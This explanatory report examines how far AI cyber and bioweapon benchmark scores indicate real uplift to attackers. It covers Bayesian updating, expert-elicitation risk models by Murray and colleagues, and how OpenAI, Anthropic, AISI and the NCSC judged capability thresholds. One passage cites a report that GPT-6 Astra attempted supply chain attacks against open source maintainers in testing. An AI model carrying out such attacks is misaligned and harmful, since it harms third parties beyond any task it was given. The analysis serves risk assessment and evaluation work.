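Risk depends just as much on what attackers could do without the model. Suppose a model raises an experienced group's attack success rate from 80% to 85%, and beginners' from 2% to 20%. The uplift is 5 percentage points for the experts and 18 for the beginners. You can't work out either figure from the model's own success rate on a benchmark.

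Even after a real attack, it may be unclear how much AI helped the attackers. In late 2026, a cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of benefit claimants off from many online services for days. Engadget calls it an AI-powered hack, but the government had not said who was responsible. Without knowing the attackers' skills and other tools, nobody can tell whether they needed AI to succeed.

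Attackers can also fail at steps that a test doesn't cover. Suppose a group has a 25% chance of producing working malware and then a 4% chance of staying undetected long enough to profit, so 1% of its attempts succeed. A model that made the malware step certain would raise this to 4%, which quadruples the risk, but the group would still fail 24 times out of 25. The model would be far more dangerous if it also helped the group hide, and a test of malware writing alone can't show whether it does.

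Finally, a benchmark's targets stay fixed, but a company can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does. The risk therefore depends partly on whether attackers or defenders adopt a new model faster.

### How much a score should change an estimate

A score is indirect evidence of uplift, so a reader needs to know how far to move an estimate when one is published. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the answer in odds:

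odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the result from a model that gives attackers serious uplift, divided by the chance of getting it from a model that doesn't. The percentages in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose evaluators believe, before testing a model, that there is a 10% chance it gives serious uplift, or odds of 1 to 9. On their benchmark, a model that gives serious uplift has a 95% chance of scoring high, but a model that doesn't still has a 60% chance, because the tasks are short and clearly specified and nobody defends the targets. If the model scores high, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The odds rise to about 1.6 to 9, so the probability of serious uplift rises only from 10% to 15%.

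A low score on the same benchmark can be much stronger evidence, but the same low percentage can also be almost worthless if the evaluators made little effort to get the best out of the model. With strong elicitation, a model that gives serious uplift has a 5% chance of scoring low, compared with 40% for one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is one eighth, so a low score reduces the probability that the model gives serious uplift from 10% to about 1.4%. With weak elicitation, a model that gives serious uplift might score low 30% of the time. Compared with the same 40%, the ratio is 0.75, and the probability falls to about 8%.

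The table adds a more realistic test, which models without serious uplift rarely pass.

| Test (illustrative) | Chance of a high score with serious uplift | Chance without it | Probability of serious uplift after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, weak elicitation | 70% | 60% | 11% | 8% |
| Easy, strong elicitation | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Realistic, weak elicitation | 70% | 10% | 44% | 4% |
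| Realistic, strong elicitation | 95% | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |

Better elicitation mostly makes low scores more informative, while more realistic tests mostly do the same for high scores. Making a test harder doesn't necessarily do both. Suppose a test is so hard that a dangerous model scores high only 30% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. If a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, a high score raises that to 77%, but a low score only lowers it to 7%. An easy benchmark can still help rule danger out, because a dangerous model would be unlikely to score low on it.

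Several easy benchmarks of the same kind can't replace one good test, because they share the same weaknesses. A model that does well on one short, undefended exercise will probably do well on the others. If ten such benchmarks gave independent evidence, high scores on all of them would raise the probability from 10% to about 92%. In the extreme case, the first result raises it to 15% and the other nine add nothing.

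The hardest number to estimate is how often models that don't provide serious uplift still score high. This requires measuring uplift directly in experiments with people, as Hong and colleagues did with novices in a laboratory. Their trial ruled out a large effect for models from a generation that had outscored virologists on a written test, which suggests that high scores on such tests are weak evidence of serious uplift for beginners. But a single trial can't provide a rate, and this one didn't rule out a moderate effect.

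### Asking experts what a score means for attackers

Because there are so few direct measurements, some researchers ask experts to estimate risk from benchmark scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, describes a criminal group that uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would successfully develop and deploy the malware. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% for a group without AI.

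The evidence came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked the experts what the group's chance of success would be if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. The experts, split into two panels, wrote down their estimates, discussed them within their panel for five minutes and then revised them. The table gives the revised estimates.

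| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else in the attack changed, expected harm would be about one and a half times what it is without AI according to Group B's estimate for the hardest task, and almost three times according to Group A's.

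Both groups had the same information about the tasks. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development involves many connected problems, that success on isolated exercises is weak evidence of being able to do it, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. Measuring the model's success rate better would not have settled this disagreement, because the experts disagreed about what success on the tasks implies.

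A longer task was not always more dangerous. Two members of Group A gave lower estimates for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although Unbreakable took the fastest team almost three times as long. One of them considered Unbreakable tedious rather than creative, and thought that finding flaws like those in Network Tools would be more useful to an attacker.

The estimates come from very few experts, only five for the three hardest tasks. Those five probably count for fewer than five independent opinions, since estimates within each group converged during discussion. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Some participants felt pulled towards higher estimates because the tasks came in order of increasing difficulty. Participants also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve the task once or every time, which can be the difference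 between a success rate near zero and one near 100%.

### Estimating the risk of whole attacks

In December 2025, the same team applied its method to complete attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. For each tactic, they estimated the attacker's chance of success with and without AI, assuming the earlier tactics had succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds. They separately estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

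Each estimate is a range rather than a single number. A computer draws a value at random from every range, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times. The result is a distribution of possible yearly damage, which shows how the uncertainties in individual factors combine.

The evidence about AI came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. With the best scores of autumn 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench), estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Estimated risk was considerably higher still with an AI that could reliably do every task. No single factor explained the increases, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

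Human experts provided the AI estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with reasons and a range for each. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the output for implausible values.

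The risk estimates depended heavily on whether human experts or a language model supplied the inputs. In the ransomware scenario, where both gave estimates, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these inputs are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. If the language model also underestimated risk in the other eight scenarios, the published results are too low.

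The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate was a third of the value given for attackers without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and present them as a starting point for criticism.

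The method also relies on a simplification that doesn't match how models behave. Experts must assume that a model which can solve a given task more than nine times out of ten can also solve every easier task and will usually fail at anything harder. This lets one task stand for a model's overall ability. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues acknowledged exceptions but called them rare. Yet in the government tests they cited, the models were unreliable on up to three of the 14 Cybench tasks that the fastest team had solved within 32 minutes, and some models solved a few of the harder tasks. The ranking of tasks by difficulty is also rough. A long solving time can reflect tedious work rather than difficulty, and BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked its tasks.

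The exceptions matter because attackers need particular skills. A model that solves a very hard encryption puzzle but fails at simple network tasks would count as highly capable in these estimates, although it might be of little use to a ransomware group. A model that does well on network tasks but can't solve the puzzle could be more dangerous than its hardest solved task suggests. Both benchmarks also omit some necessary skills, such as social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving attackers access. The experts had to guess a model's ability at this from technical tasks.

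If poor elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate what a model can do, every risk estimate that uses its scores will be too low, and averaging over more scenarios won't correct the error. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on the method, don't include the probability of this error, but they expect that it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they did. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, though more people would presumably attempt an attack if it became easier.

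Numerical estimates have an advantage over a phrase such as "significantly increased risk" because we can check them against events. One of the ransomware models predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can do everything in BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't happen, something in the model is wrong, but even if it does, AI may not be the cause, since attackers' habits and companies' defences are changing at the same time.

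### How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

AI developers mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds, without estimating expected harm. They describe a dangerous ability in advance and commit to certain protections if a model reaches it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit how often harm may occur. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. A capability threshold doesn't include such a rate, so it can't show how much risk remains after the developer adds protections.

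In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework describes a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

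Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench and found exploitable zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in browsers and operating systems by itself. The discoveries are more telling evidence of risk than the score, because an attacker could use a new flaw in a widely used browser, while the score shows that the model can solve problems the benchmark's makers chose.

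OpenAI still had to judge whether the results met its definition, because no test can establish how many flaws are enough for "many" systems or which products count as hardened. Some results suggested that the definition wasn't met, such as Astra's failure on every elite challenge in Irregular's tests. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited that failure, although a more cautious company could reply that an attacker needs only a few successes.

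The standard of proof was also a matter of judgement. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A developer could say this if it thought there was a 10% chance that a model was that capable, but saying that a model has reached the level implies much more confidence. Acting on the weaker statement is sensible if the protections are a much smaller burden than the harm they might prevent.

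Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September 2026, had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Tests can show whether a model answers expert questions correctly, plans experiments well or helps people with harmless laboratory work. But nobody can run the decisive experiment for either threshold, which would be to let people try to make a weapon. For known weapons, specialists can at least compare the model's help with the steps that were difficult in past weapons programmes. Novel weapons have no such record, so the conclusion about them depends more on experts' judgement of what a weapon-maker would still lack.

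A finding that a model has not reached a threshold also depends more heavily on elicitation. If Anthropic was wrong about CB-1, it applied protections the model did not need, whereas if it was wrong about CB-2 because its testers failed to bring out an ability, the model would have weaker protections than it should. In the illustrative example, the probability of serious uplift after a low score was 8% with weak elicitation, instead of 1.4%.

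### Acting on results that prove less than they seem to

Many specialists think that high scores exaggerate the danger. Group B made the typical argument in the pilot study, that exercises leave out most of what makes real attacks difficult. AISI agrees that obstacles remain between solving Zero Energy and committing a successful crime. Mathur reports that an attacker would have to get past a model's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outpace any security team. But Group B's argument has become weaker as tests have become more realistic, since two models solved even Zero Energy.

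AISI treats its results as a minimum and believes that the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported, according to Engadget. It didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, who might do more with them than they can do alone. This is a good argument about capability, but a model that is more capable than its score suggests may still cause little damage because few attackers can use it or because defenders act in time. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, since one is mostly talking about what the model can do and the other about the conditions in which it would be used.

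Others put less weight on any single result and act on the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend, and that AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of faster progress.

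The trend matters because improving defences takes time. Suppose a company needs 18 months to replace an old system. By the time it finished, models would handle tasks nearly five times as long if task length doubles every eight months, or about 14 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. In either case, a company that prepares only for today's models would be late.

A trend in benchmark results is not a trend in risk. The UK government cited AISI's figures in an open letter to business leaders, and Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports them as a doubling of "frontier model capabilities" every four months. AISI had measured the length of certain hacking exercises that models can complete, and a doubling in that length does not mean that capabilities in general, or the number of successful attacks, double at the same rate. The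 government's advice was more measured, recommending the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones.

The NCSC rejected an exaggerated reading of the Zero Energy test but still acted on the results. Haigh warned against taking them as proof that AI can already reliably break into any hardened organisation, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He also said they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to review it.

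Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. His warning depends on both AISI's test and the NCSC's knowledge of real networks. The test showed what the models could do to one well-protected network, but not how secure other networks are. The NCSC judges, from its work with organisations, that many of them may be less secure. Neither source establishes how large a share the models could compromise.

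Organisations can justify precautions without proof. Suppose a breach would cost a company £10 million, and precautions costing £200,000 a year would halve the chance of one. The precautions are worth buying if the yearly chance of a breach without them is above 4%. A company that put that chance at 3% before the test and 6% afterwards should decide to buy them, even though a breach is still unlikely.

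Most of Haigh's advice would be useful even if the models turned out to be less dangerous than they look. He recommended disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, repairing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and rehearsing the response to an attack. These measures also work against human attackers, and Haigh acknowledged that none of them is new. Some have drawbacks, however. Repairing flaws within hours leaves little time to check that an update won't break something else, and an organisation may depend on the old system it should take offline. For those measures, the size of the risk matters, and a success rate on one simulated network does little to help estimate it.
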